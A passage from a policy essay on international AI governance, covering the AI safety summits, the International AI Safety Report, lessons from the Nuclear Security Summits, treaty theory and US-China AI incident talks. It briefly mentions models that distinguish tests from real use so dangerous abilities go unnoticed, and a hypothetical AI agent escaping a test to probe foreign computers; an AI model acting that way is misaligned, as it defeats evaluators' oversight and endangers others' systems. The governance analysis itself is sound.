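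The Chinese government's presence did little to bring about the commitments. Zhipu signed on the day of the leaders' session, to which the hosts had not invited China. The company might have hesitated if Beijing had boycotted the whole summit, but that is a guess.

These findings are a problem for the five-premise argument, because its premises have to be true of the same risks. China's cooperation matters most for open-weight models that could help a terrorist, but the summits have had the least visible effect on those models. The commitments have worked best on American companies, which Washington could regulate without any summit. Premise (3) is therefore true of some conduct, but so far the evidence for it is weakest for the risks that most support premise (1).

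### The International AI Safety Report

The summits' main attempt to provide shared evidence is the report that governments at Bletchley asked Yoshua Bengio to lead. According to IISD, a Canadian think tank, the British government commissions the report and the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) provides a secretariat. An interim version came out at the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025, and the second on 3 February 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi summit.

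More than 100 experts contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Governments nominate people to an advisory panel that gives only technical feedback on drafts. The writers decide what goes in, and the report recommends no policies. A government that nominates a panel member therefore supports the report but doesn't necessarily agree with its findings.

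Chinese experts contribute to the report at several levels. In July 2025 the Chinese government's nominee was Yi Zeng, then listed as a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing, were senior advisers to the 2026 edition, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI belonged to the writing group. But the 18 companies that reviewed the text include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and no Chinese developer, so the report had little input from the Chinese companies whose models it discusses.

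The American government has left the *International AI Safety Report*, though in 2023 people had worried that China would be the one to leave such a project. The UK Government's page for the report still listed an American nominee, a lawyer at the Commerce Department, in July 2025. The 2026 edition names 29 countries, the same ones as before except the United States, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD. Bengio said that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final one.

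It is hard to identify any government decision that resulted from the report, but it does give officials facts they can use. The 2026 edition records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It also warns that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. Ministers who want to fund better testing, including those in China, can cite both findings.

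Without Bletchley, governments would have waited much longer for an account of AI risk with such wide backing. Scientists would still have written surveys, but the UN panel's first report came out only in 2026, more than two years after Bletchley. Including China has made a clearer difference to the summits' report than to anything else they have produced. The same scientists could have written nearly the same text without a Chinese nominee, but China's participation helps the report gain acceptance, because Chinese officials can hardly dismiss as Western propaganda a document that their own nominee reviewed.

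### The Nuclear Security Summits

It is too early to judge the long-term effects of the AI summits, but an older series shows what non-binding meetings can do. President Barack Obama proposed the Nuclear Security Summits in 2009 to keep terrorists from getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the materials needed for a nuclear bomb. Leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. In all, 53 countries took part, including the United States, Russia and China.

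Each summit adopted a communiqué by consensus, which made it cautious. The more substantial commitments were the pledges that countries brought with them. A "house gift" was a promise by a single country, for example to give up its highly enriched uranium or convert a reactor to a safer fuel. A "gift basket" was a joint promise by a group of countries that wanted to go further than the communiqué. Governments reported on their progress at the next summit, which gave them a deadline every two years.

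*The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018) counts more than 935 pledges over the four meetings, an average of 18 per country. The White House (2016) counted only about 260 at the first three, evidently using a narrower definition, and said that countries had carried out more than three-quarters of them. Much of this evidence comes from governments describing their own conduct, although it is hard to fake a shipment of uranium out of the country.

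The physical results were considerable. By the last summit, countries had removed enough highly enriched uranium and plutonium for over 150 nuclear weapons from more than 50 facilities in 30 states, according to *International cooperation to enhance nuclear security*, a chapter by Kile from the Swedish research institute SIPRI. They had also shut down or converted 24 reactors and isotope plants that used highly enriched uranium. A 2005 treaty amendment on protecting nuclear material gained enough ratifications to take effect in 2016, and the number of countries that had ratified it grew fivefold during the summit years.

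Some of this would have happened without the summits. The United States had been helping other countries secure nuclear material since the Soviet Union collapsed, and it expanded those programmes after the attacks of September 2001. Kutchesfahani and colleagues write that only 22 countries still had weapons-usable material in 2018, down from more than 50, but the higher figure seems to be a peak from before the summits. Their narrower finding, that at least eight participating countries eliminated their stocks during the series, is a fairer measure of progress in that period. Even so, the summits probably sped up removals more often than they caused them.

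At the 2014 summit in The Hague, 35 countries, not including China, signed a "gift basket", a joint pledge to meet the aims of international security guidelines and to accept regular reviews by foreign experts. The Netherlands then had the International Atomic Energy Agency circulate the text so that any member of the agency could join, and China and India did so in 2016. Opening the text to other countries allowed China to join later, whereas insisting on everyone's agreement in 2014 might have produced a weaker text.

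### Russia's withdrawal and the end of the series

In March 2014, a few days after Russia annexed Crimea, Russia and the United States both endorsed the text of the summit in The Hague, The Moscow Times reported. By November Russia had announced it would not attend the next summit. It complained that small groups of countries, with the hosts' support, were using the summits to write guidelines that much larger organisations would have to follow. In 2016 Vladimir Putin said Russia had been invited to help draft only one of the five action plans for that year's meeting (Reif and Horner, 2016, *Summit Looks Ahead Amid Concerns*).

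Russia's complaint about drafting may have been a pretext, since relations were deteriorating and Russia also ended most of its direct cooperation with the United States on nuclear security in late 2014. But the complaint was specific, and China could make a similar one about the leaders' session in Seoul.

The 2016 summit was the last. Its participants handed the work to five existing bodies, including the UN, the International Atomic Energy Agency and Interpol, and some participants formed a contact group of senior officials to meet every year. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist on nuclear terrorism, thought the action plans for these bodies added little to what they were already doing. Progress had slowed before the series ended. One index showed no improvement between 2014 and 2016 in the basic measures that protect nuclear sites, such as guarding against theft by insiders. Kile attributes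 this partly to leaders' preference for pledges that would produce quick, visible results.

The summits also left out military plutonium and highly enriched uranium. By one estimate that Kile cites, only 17 per cent of the world's stock of these materials was in civilian use.

### Where the comparison fails

An AI summit could collect pledges like those countries have made about nuclear material, but it would be much harder to know whether anyone had kept them. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and a country that ships its stock abroad no longer has it. An AI model is a file, so a company can promise to withdraw one while copies remain on thousands of computers. Pledges to adopt safety frameworks are also hard to check because there is nothing physical to measure.

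The nuclear pledges were also fairly easy to keep. Many concerned research reactors that could run on less dangerous fuel, and every participating government wanted to keep bombs away from terrorists. An AI company that holds back a model loses sales, and its government may think the country loses power as well. Private companies own the models, so a minister who makes a pledge about them can keep it only by persuading the companies or passing a law.

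The nuclear summits also had a sponsor in an American president, who started the series, hosted it twice and gave other leaders a reason to come with something to offer. The AI summits have no such sponsor, and the current American government is unlikely to become one.

Despite these differences, AI summits will probably follow the same pattern as the nuclear summits, which achieved the most where countries had the least to lose and almost nothing on the military stocks they cared about. Countries will probably agree on reporting accidents well before they agree to any limit on the open-weight models that Chinese companies hope to sell to the world.

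### Have the summits become trade fairs?

Many people who supported the Bletchley summit think later summits have lost their purpose. Attendance grew more than sixfold between Bletchley and Paris, while the official theme moved from safety to action and then to impact. Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen followed with a €200 billion fund for Europe. A year later, American officials went to New Delhi partly to sell American technology.

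In the most damaging account of the Paris summit, Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the organisers put discussion of Bengio's report in a back room, and that an opening speaker told delegates they could dismiss existential risk, the danger that AI might destroy humanity, as science fiction. Researchers and companies presented their work on security threats and safety frameworks at events they had hurriedly arranged in hotels around the city.

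The last detail matters most for premise (3). Paris was the deadline for the Seoul commitments and the obvious place to ask each company, in front of ministers, whether it had met them. A promise loses much of its force if the people who received it don't check whether it was kept. The governments also didn't follow through on their own plan to propose thresholds by then.

Defenders of the larger summits reply that AI safety affects more people than the few who build frontier models. In a foreword to the 2026 safety report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that for poorer countries, safety is closely tied to inclusion and capable institutions. A country that will never train a frontier model may still use one in its hospitals and banks, and it needs to know what can go wrong. Its ministers are more likely to attend a summit that also offers investment. China has asked for developing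 countries to have a greater say, so returning to a small summit might annoy Beijing even if it pleased safety researchers.

This reply is convincing for accidents, where every well-prepared country helps. It is much weaker for dangerous models, because only a handful of governments have developers to restrain, and signatures from a hundred other countries would not make up for the absence of one of them. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks it would be a mistake to return the summits to extreme risks, because combining that subject with investment and inclusion would water down the texts on all three. He would rather give safety its own channels. Velasco and colleagues, writing before the Paris summit, wanted to keep safety and the other topics at one summit but on separate tracks.

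Size alone does not explain the drift, because the nuclear summits brought together more than 50 leaders and still kept to nuclear security for six years, leaving disarmament and the rest of nuclear policy to other forums. Senior officials from each country, known as sherpas, prepared every meeting and followed up on the previous one. At the AI summits, each new host has been free to choose the subject, and no host has yet had to begin by reporting on the promises made at the previous summit.

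## One forum or several

The nuclear summits could stay on one subject because other forums dealt with the rest of nuclear policy. Premise (4) is that AI safety should have one main forum rather than several separate ones. In 2023, even people who wanted to invite China had doubts about this.

How many governments a forum should include and how many forums there should be are separate questions that are easy to confuse. Political scientists have studied both, mostly in trade and environmental policy. Their work supports the fear that a forum that includes China would agree on less than a forum of allies, but it doesn't follow that the smaller forum would make anyone safer.

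### The least enthusiastic government

The best-known argument against large forums is the "law of the least ambitious program", which the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal described in *The Politics of International Fisheries Management* (1980). Under this law, if a measure needs the consent of every significant party, and the parties judge it only on its own merits, they will agree only to "those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

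Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, set out the law's three assumptions: governments decide by unanimity or something close to it, they choose by weighing the likely consequences, and each cares only about its own gains and losses and is indifferent to benefits for others. The third assumption fits the United States and China badly. A government that dislikes its rival's gains has an extra reason to reject a proposal, so these two may agree on even less than the law predicts.

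Underdal acknowledged that arguments, payments or pressure can change a reluctant government's position. In 1998 he added that only pivotal parties, the ones an agreement cannot do without, have a veto in practice. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, took effect even though the United States had rejected it.

No government has a formal veto at the AI summits. Any of them can decline to endorse a text and the rest can go ahead, as they did in Paris without the United States and Britain. A reluctant government gains a veto in practice only if the host insists on its signature. Whether the host should insist depends on the subject. China is pivotal to any limit on publishing dangerous open-weight models, but the allies who planned tests of American models in 2023 could manage without it.

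Some international bodies avoid the law of the least ambitious program by voting, though less often than their rules allow. Hovi and Sprinz cite a database of environmental agreements in which the formal rules required unanimity or consensus in 47 per cent of cases, but governments relied on one or the other in 79 per cent.

A unanimity rule also protects existing measures, which are sometimes more ambitious than the alternatives. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked sanctions on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990, but once the sanctions were in place, any permanent member could block their removal.

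The AI summits have no such protection, because each host drafts a new text from scratch. Governments that want strict commitments therefore have no existing text to defend. The plan to propose danger thresholds disappeared between Seoul and Paris without anyone having to vote against it. If a summit text stayed in force until the participants agreed to change it, governments that want strict commitments would have the advantage, but reluctant governments would foresee this and resist the first text harder.

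The order in which plans are considered also affects the outcome. Suppose two governments would each accept either a modest plan or a demanding one rather than have no plan. If the modest plan comes up first, the government that prefers the demanding plan can veto it, knowing that the other will then accept the demanding one. The host of an AI summit sets the agenda and therefore has some influence over how ambitious the result is.

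### Wide membership and deep commitments

Underdal's law suggests a trade-off between breadth, meaning how many countries join an agreement, and depth, meaning how much it asks of them. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom turned this into a model in 1998. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains it with an example of eleven countries that share a body of water. The countries are ranked from strictest to most lenient by how much pollution they want to allow, and they vote on one limit for everybody.

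Under majority rule, countries adopt the limit that the middle country prefers. If all eleven countries join, that is the sixth strictest. If only the five strictest join, it is the third strictest, and the limit is much tighter. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom concluded that organisations that start small and grow tend to end up with deeper cooperation than those that start large. Nikkei attributed a similar view on AI to Japan in 2023, that the G7 should agree first and China could join later.

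Even if its assumptions hold, the model does not prove that the smaller group is better, because the group gets more from its five members and nothing from the other six. But Gilligan mainly disputes the assumption that every member must accept the same limit. If each country can have its own limit, adding a reluctant country gives the others no reason to relax theirs, because a country that wants to keep polluting gains nothing if its neighbours pollute more.

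He works through an example with five countries. Without a treaty, four of them would each emit 1 unit of pollution and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. If the four make a treaty without the fifth, the total falls to about 3.5. If all five join and each accepts a different limit, it falls to about 2.2, although the fifth country still emits far more than any other. The other four also cut their combined pollution further when the fifth joins, from about 1.5 units to 0.8, because the fifth now cuts its pollution in return.

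Some real treaties work this way. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer let its members emit different amounts, and when it took effect in 1989 they accounted for 82 per cent of the world's consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals.

Gilligan's result depends on a rule that a treaty takes effect only if every invited country accepts it. Without that rule, the fifth country would do better to stay out and enjoy the cleaner water. AI developers face a similar temptation, since a company that freely publishes its models gains users when its rivals hold theirs back. Gilligan also accepts that some agreements, such as those for a shared currency, need one policy for everyone.

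AI safety includes both kinds of problem. Accident reporting can work even if countries' rules differ. If one country required a report within three days and another within fifteen, every report would still be useful. A limit on publishing dangerous models has to be about equally strict everywhere, because the risk depends on the least strict country. Gilligan's reply is therefore least helpful for problems of this second kind, which are also the ones where China's cooperation matters most.

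Leaving China out would not solve that problem. Allies could write a stricter text, but it would not apply to Chinese companies.

Later researchers have questioned whether the trade-off is as simple as in the early models. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, argue that depth has several dimensions, including how specific an agreement is. An agreement could therefore be precise about accident reports and vague about everything else.

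In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov find a trade-off between breadth and depth in first agreements among groups of countries, but expect none in follow-up agreements. If AI agreements followed that pattern, it would be reasonable to accept a weak first text in order to include everyone. So far they have not followed it. The ministers' statement in Seoul, which China did not endorse, was more specific about thresholds than the later Paris statement, which China endorsed.

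### A worked example

Suppose the United States has 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China has 15 per cent and everyone else has 10 per cent. Each one's safety rules get a strictness score from 0 (no rules) to 10. Assume for now that China has no rules unless it joins an agreement, and that everyone keeps their promises.

If the problem is additive, each country's rules count in proportion to its computing power:

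Protection = 0.75 × US strictness + 0.15 × China's strictness + 0.10 × the others' strictness

A group without China that agrees on a strictness of *s* gets 0.85*s*, while a forum of all three that agrees on a strictness of *t* gets *t*. The larger forum is therefore better only if *t* is more than 0.85*s*. For example, if the allies would agree on 8 by themselves, they get 6.8, so including China is better only if all three would agree on a strictness above 6.8.

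If this is a weakest-link problem, everyone's protection equals the lowest strictness anywhere. The allies' protection is then 0, however strict their own rules are, because China has no rules. Any agreement that includes China gives them more protection, even one with a strictness of only 1.

| Arrangement | Protection if additive | Protection if weakest-link |
|---|---|---|
| US and others at 8, China at 0 | 6.8 | 0 |
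| Everyone at 7 | 7.0 | 7 |
| Everyone at 5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| US and others at 8, China at 3 | 7.25 | 3 |

The 85 per cent figure is what remains after subtracting China's share. If that share is about 10 per cent, as Epoch AI estimates, the wider text would have to keep more than 90 per cent of the allies' strictness. For additive risks, the case for diluting a text to include China is weak as long as American chip controls keep its share small. The controls make no difference to the weakest-link column unless they leave China unable to build the dangerous system at all.

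Leaving out the United States has a larger effect in the same calculation. A forum of China and everyone else would score only 2.5, even with the strictest possible rules. The United States refused the Paris statement and China accepted it, so the United States may well be the least enthusiastic party a host has to worry about.

The last row describes both Gilligan's solution, a single agreement with different limits, and a pair of agreements in which the allies hold themselves to 8 and a wider forum sets a minimum of 3. Its result is the best in the additive column. In the weakest-link column, it is better than the allies acting alone but worse than a common score of 5. Governments therefore gain from having both agreements, unless work on the stricter one uses up time and goodwill that could have raised the minimum.

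The example leaves out a good deal, including China's own rules. If those rules would score 4 without any forum, the allies' arrangement rises to 7.4, and the wider text has to keep more than 92.5 per cent of the allies' strictness to do better. For a weakest-link risk, a wider text that scored 3 would then add nothing, and it could do harm if China relaxed its rules to match. The assumption that China would score zero without a forum is closer to the truth for open-weight models, since China's rules do little to restrict their publication.

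Governments may also break their promises. If everyone signs at 7 but China behaves as though it had signed at 2, the additive score is 6.25, less than the allies would have had alone.

Computing power is a poor measure of some dangers as well, because a model that helps a terrorist could come from a company with a tiny share of the world's chips. The scores also leave out the possible drawbacks of including China, such as leaks or less candid discussion.

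### Centralised or fragmented governance

Most of the theory so far is about how many governments belong in one agreement. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) ask how many institutions there should be in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* They call governance centralised if one umbrella body has authority over an issue, and fragmented if several bodies cover it, with different members and often different rules. These are the ends of a scale. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while environmental policy is divided among hundreds of agreements.

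A central body has more power over its members and over other organisations. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. Without such a body, policies can contradict each other for years. For example, the Montreal Protocol encouraged industry to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took almost thirty years to agree on how to correct this.

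Centralisation also saves money. Every forum needs its own secretariat, meetings and experts, and people who understand machine learning are scarce. Small countries and charities have to choose which forums to attend because, unlike large governments, they can't send delegates to all of them.

However, large organisations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26 per cent. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. At the pace reported by the UN's scientific panel, the length of the software tasks AI agents can manage would double at least 13 times in 91 months.

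A central body can also be brittle, because a single failure affects everything it does. Lobbyists can concentrate their efforts on it, and Cihon and colleagues point to companies' undue influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. Fragmentation has a similar weakness, since powerful countries and companies have the resources to take part in every forum. A central body that survives without achieving much may be worse than one that collapses, because it hinders better attempts.

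The climate example shows that weakening an agreement may not even keep countries in it. Negotiators put few legal obligations into the 2015 Paris Agreement so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States later left.

Cihon and colleagues did not choose between one central body and several separate ones. They thought that a well-designed central body with a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad design could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They expected fragmentation to continue and recommended watching whether the separate bodies contradicted one another, cooperated and filled gaps.

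Later commentators mostly share this expectation. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) called some fragmentation inevitable, and a commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations described 2025 as the year when hopes for a coherent global approach gave way to separate regulations. They may be right that fragmentation will last, but that isn't evidence that it works.

This debate concerns organisations with authority, and the AI summits have none. Making them the main venue would avoid most of the dangers of centralisation, since a two-day meeting without binding rules is hard to capture and easy to replace. It would also miss most of the benefits, because a summit cannot require the G7 or the UN to change a conflicting standard.

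### Forum shopping

When several forums cover the same issue, a government can choose the one where it is most likely to get what it wants, which political scientists call forum shopping. It can move an issue, abandon an organisation, start a new one or play several off against each other. In the dispute over intellectual property in trade, developing countries wanted to discuss the subject in a UN trade body. Rich countries resisted and pushed it towards the World Intellectual Property Organization and then into the WTO.

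Cihon and colleagues report that the United States has led most successful moves of this kind, so forum shopping tends to favour powerful states. It also makes rules easier to evade. In Cato Unbound (2007), the legal scholar Kal Raustiala described "strategic inconsistency", in which a state deliberately creates a conflicting rule in another forum and can then claim to be following international law whichever rule it obeys. States can also forum shop when they have a dispute. Busch notes in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade* (2007) that a country with a trade complaint can often take it to a regional body, take it to the WTO or not file it at all.

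Competition could also make forums better. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist, suggested in another essay for Cato Unbound (2007) that organisations might improve if they feared losing a great power, though he thought the opposite was also possible. Campaigners have sometimes gained by moving to a new forum. When talks on landmines stalled in the 1990s, campaigners and sympathetic governments left the existing forum and produced the Ottawa Treaty, which bans the weapons. The United States, Russia and China have never joined it, and a similar move on dangerous AI models would produce a strict treaty among countries that mostly don't build them.

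Pratt (2018) argues in *Race to the Bottom?* that the effect of overlapping institutions depends on how different their functions are. When they are substitutes, forum shopping generally weakens their power to change what states do.

A practical way to judge a new AI forum is to check whether it sets rules on something an existing forum already covers. If two forums both set limits on publishing model weights, a government can adopt the looser limit and call itself responsible. If one sets limits and the other trains officials, a government can still use the second as an excuse for neglecting the first, but it can't claim that taking part in the training meets the same obligation.

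### The network of AI safety institutes

The network of AI safety institutes is the strongest example of specialised work that goes on without China. Governments formed it at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the United States called its first meeting for that November in San Francisco. GZERO Media's *National safety institutes — assemble!* lists the members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Gina Raimondo described the work as coordination with "our allies and like-minded partners". In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name, as several of the institutes had already done.

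The members began testing models together in 2024. American, British and Singaporean experts led the first exercise, on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1, mainly to learn how hard it is for testers in different countries to get comparable results. A second exercise covered ten languages, including Mandarin, and found that models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. A third looked at AI agents.

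These results are modest, and they concern testing methods more than decisions about particular models. But a summit of ministers can't do this kind of work. Two institutes have to agree on the wording of a question, the model's settings and what counts as a dangerous answer before a shared threshold means anything. Ten members with some trust in one another can settle these details faster than a hundred governments can.

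China's absence does limited damage to this work because anyone can download and test an open-weight model. The American institute published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025 without the Chinese government's help. But foreign testers can examine a Chinese model only after its developer has published it, when it is too late to hold back. Testing before release would require the company's consent and probably Beijing's, and the network's documents cannot secure either.

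The network therefore complements an inclusive forum. It can develop a test for biological danger, and a wider forum can then ask China to apply that test to its own companies. Chinese officials may reject a method that Western institutes designed without them, which was a fear at the workshop Garfinkel and Heim described. But a test is easier to accept than a rule because Chinese scientists can run it themselves and publish any flaws they find.

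### The G7 and Pax Silica

The G7's work on advanced AI began at its 2023 summit in Hiroshima, Japan. The Hiroshima process produced the code of conduct for companies and a framework for them to report on their own practices. In May 2026 officials updated the framework, adding sources of data and encouraging companies to use the OECD's categories for AI incidents. Tanner and colleagues report that the leaders did not mention it in their texts from Évian, France, a month later.

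France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies to lunch with the leaders at Évian, and also brought in India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt. The meeting's clearest commitments concerned children, and included design rules for chatbots and action against AI-generated abuse material.

The G7 can bring the heads of the leading American AI companies together with several of the governments that regulate them. Its small membership makes agreement easier but doesn't make leaders want it, and even these seven close partners have let AI safety slip down the agenda.

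Pax Silica is a different kind of group, launched by the American government in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined at a meeting in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories. At that meeting, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI.

The group's founding declaration is non-binding, and its first funded project will help trusted goods move faster through Panama's ports. Tanner and colleagues report that several people at an expert meeting in July questioned what the group offered without a public plan. After the US government made Anthropic withdraw two of its models in June, many members were seeking reassurance that they would keep their access to American models.

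Pax Silica does not set safety standards, so it does not compete with a forum on safety, but it could still undermine one indirectly. Some of the experts feared that Pax Silica and WAICO would together push countries into two camps. A government that has to choose a camp to get chips may find it harder to support a common limit on dangerous models.

### The UN dialogue and its scientific panel

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the main alternative that includes China. Governments promised the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, and the General Assembly established it in resolution 79/325. The first session, on 6 and 7 July 2026, was open to all 193 member states, along with companies, researchers and civil society. Diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. Its four themes were the opportunities of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy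 AI, and human rights and oversight.

Six months of consultation beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments gave the top rank to capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack computers, skills and institutions for AI. Most other groups ranked safety first.

This finding matters to anyone who wants to move safety talks to the UN. Most member states have no frontier developer to restrain, and many have too few people who can run or regulate an AI system, so their preference is reasonable. But it also means that a forum in which every state counts equally will probably spend most of its effort on something other than the most dangerous models. Expanding the AI summits has had a similar effect.

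A defender of the UN could reply, as defenders of the larger AI summits do, that capacity-building is part of safety. It does help with accidents, but it does little to control open-weight models, because a well-trained ministry in Nairobi has no authority over a laboratory in Hangzhou or San Francisco.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may prove more useful than the dialogue. It has 40 members from all five UN regions, and its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Its first report, which informed the dialogue, covers seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on jobs, human rights and children. The panel argues that policymakers need evidence, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. The panel next plans shorter briefs on the environment, child safety and how well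 different forms of regulation work.

The panel's work overlaps with the summits' *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio also leads. Experts at the July meeting thought different forums were converging on the same risks, partly because of the two bodies' reports. Both reports find gaps in how risks are measured and reduced before release. The duplication takes up some of the experts' time, but the summits' report has more detail on dangerous capabilities, and the panel has a mandate from the UN General Assembly.

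The UN's main weakness is that it has not committed itself for long. The General Assembly has mandated only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027, when governments will also review the Global Digital Compact. The panel has a three-year term, so unless the Assembly renews the dialogue, the panel will outlast the meeting that was supposed to discuss its reports. The experts thought the UN's change of leadership also made the dialogue's future harder to predict.

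Several of them still called the first session a qualified success, and some thought it was the first real chance for governments in poorer countries to influence global AI policy. Others found the discussion too abstract. One suggested that the UN should coordinate the existing institutions instead of writing new rules. That role suits an organisation with many contacts and little power, though coordination is hard when the most powerful participant sends a junior official in place of a senior one.

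### Which forum should do what

| Forum | United States | China | EU | Work related to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Political texts, company commitments, scientific report |
| Institutes' network (2024 members) | Yes | No | Yes | Methods for testing models |
| G7 | Yes | No | Yes | Code of conduct, company reporting |
| Pax Silica | Yes | No | Yes | Little; mainly supply chains |
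| UN Global Dialogue | Yes, at working level | Yes | Yes | Open discussion, scientific panel |

Cihon and colleagues recommended monitoring three things: conflict between forums' rules, cooperation between forums, and gaps in what they cover. The five forums' rules have little direct conflict, mostly because the forums have made so few. Cooperation is better than one might fear, especially on scientific evidence. Gaps are the worst problem. None of the five forums has agreed on when a company should hold back an open-weight model, although this is the risk for which China's cooperation matters most.

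Supporters of a main venue can cite that gap as proof that scattered forums leave the hardest work undone. But the summits have included both China and the United States since 2023 and have not closed it either. The obstacle may be political. Cihon and colleagues warned that a central body might not settle a power struggle and could just add "a layer of complexity" to it. The experts who met in July also doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to an incident with an open-weight model.

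The evidence is clearly against a single forum. Allies would not give it their most sensitive tests, poorer countries would want it to discuss development, and one quarrel between Washington and Beijing could halt all its work at once. Having several forums has the most support, provided they do different jobs. The institutes can develop tests, the scientific panel can establish facts that nearly every government accepts, and the UN can help countries that have few experts. The United States and China can keep the most sensitive matters for direct talks.

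An inclusive forum still has two jobs: agreeing on a minimum standard for publishing dangerous models, and arranging for countries to warn one another about serious accidents. One main venue is better than several for both jobs, because developers and governments could choose the weakest of several competing standards, and competing warning systems would leave some countries uninformed. Premise (4) is therefore false for AI safety as a whole but plausible for these two subjects.

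The summits are the best available candidate for a single forum, mainly because the others have worse problems. The UN dialogue has one session left and its members put safety second, while the G20 has room for only a paragraph or two on AI. Officials will soon face this choice in practice, because the UN's second session in New York falls only a month before the Geneva summit and many of them will have to prepare for both.

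## Direct talks between the United States and China

The AI summits have not set a minimum standard for publishing dangerous models or arranged for countries to warn each other about serious accidents. The United States and China could try to do both on their own. Developers in the two countries account for nearly all the computing power used to train the most advanced models, so a deal between their governments would cover most of the relevant companies and need two signatures instead of ninety. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

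### From Geneva to the White House

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced systems and what they saw as China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese delegation, led by a senior diplomat responsible for North America, objected to American limits on technology exports. The meeting produced no joint statement, and the two sides held no second round before Biden left office.

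The presidents themselves got further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had promised this for their own arsenals in 2022, so only China's commitment was new. Nobody can verify the promise, because no nuclear power lets a rival inspect how it would launch its missiles. But both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny having made it.

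Donald Trump and Xi have held three summits in 2026. At the first, in Beijing in May, they discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Before the second, in Washington in September, officials discussed AI during trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Trade negotiators were in effect restarting work that diplomats and security officials had begun in Geneva.

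Trump and Xi spoke for about 90 minutes in the Oval Office on 24 September. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports China's account of the talks, in which Trump told Xi that AI concerned the future of humanity and that their countries should cooperate more on it. Hours earlier, Trump had posted online that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Each side described the other as agreeing with it, but the two positions are compatible only if cooperation means talking and sharing information, without new rules.

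The United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House and China's State Council announced this in nearly identical sentences, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The Americans said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese said "in November 2026". The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

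### What counts as an incident

Neither government has publicly defined an AI incident. On the day of the announcement, Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody knew which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

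The definition matters because different incidents give the two governments very different reasons to talk. Suppose an American AI agent escapes from a test and starts probing computers in Shanghai. The computers' operators would probably think the United States was attacking them. Both governments would want Washington to call within the hour, because the call might stop China from retaliating. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seems to have had such cases in mind when he told an audience in New York on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

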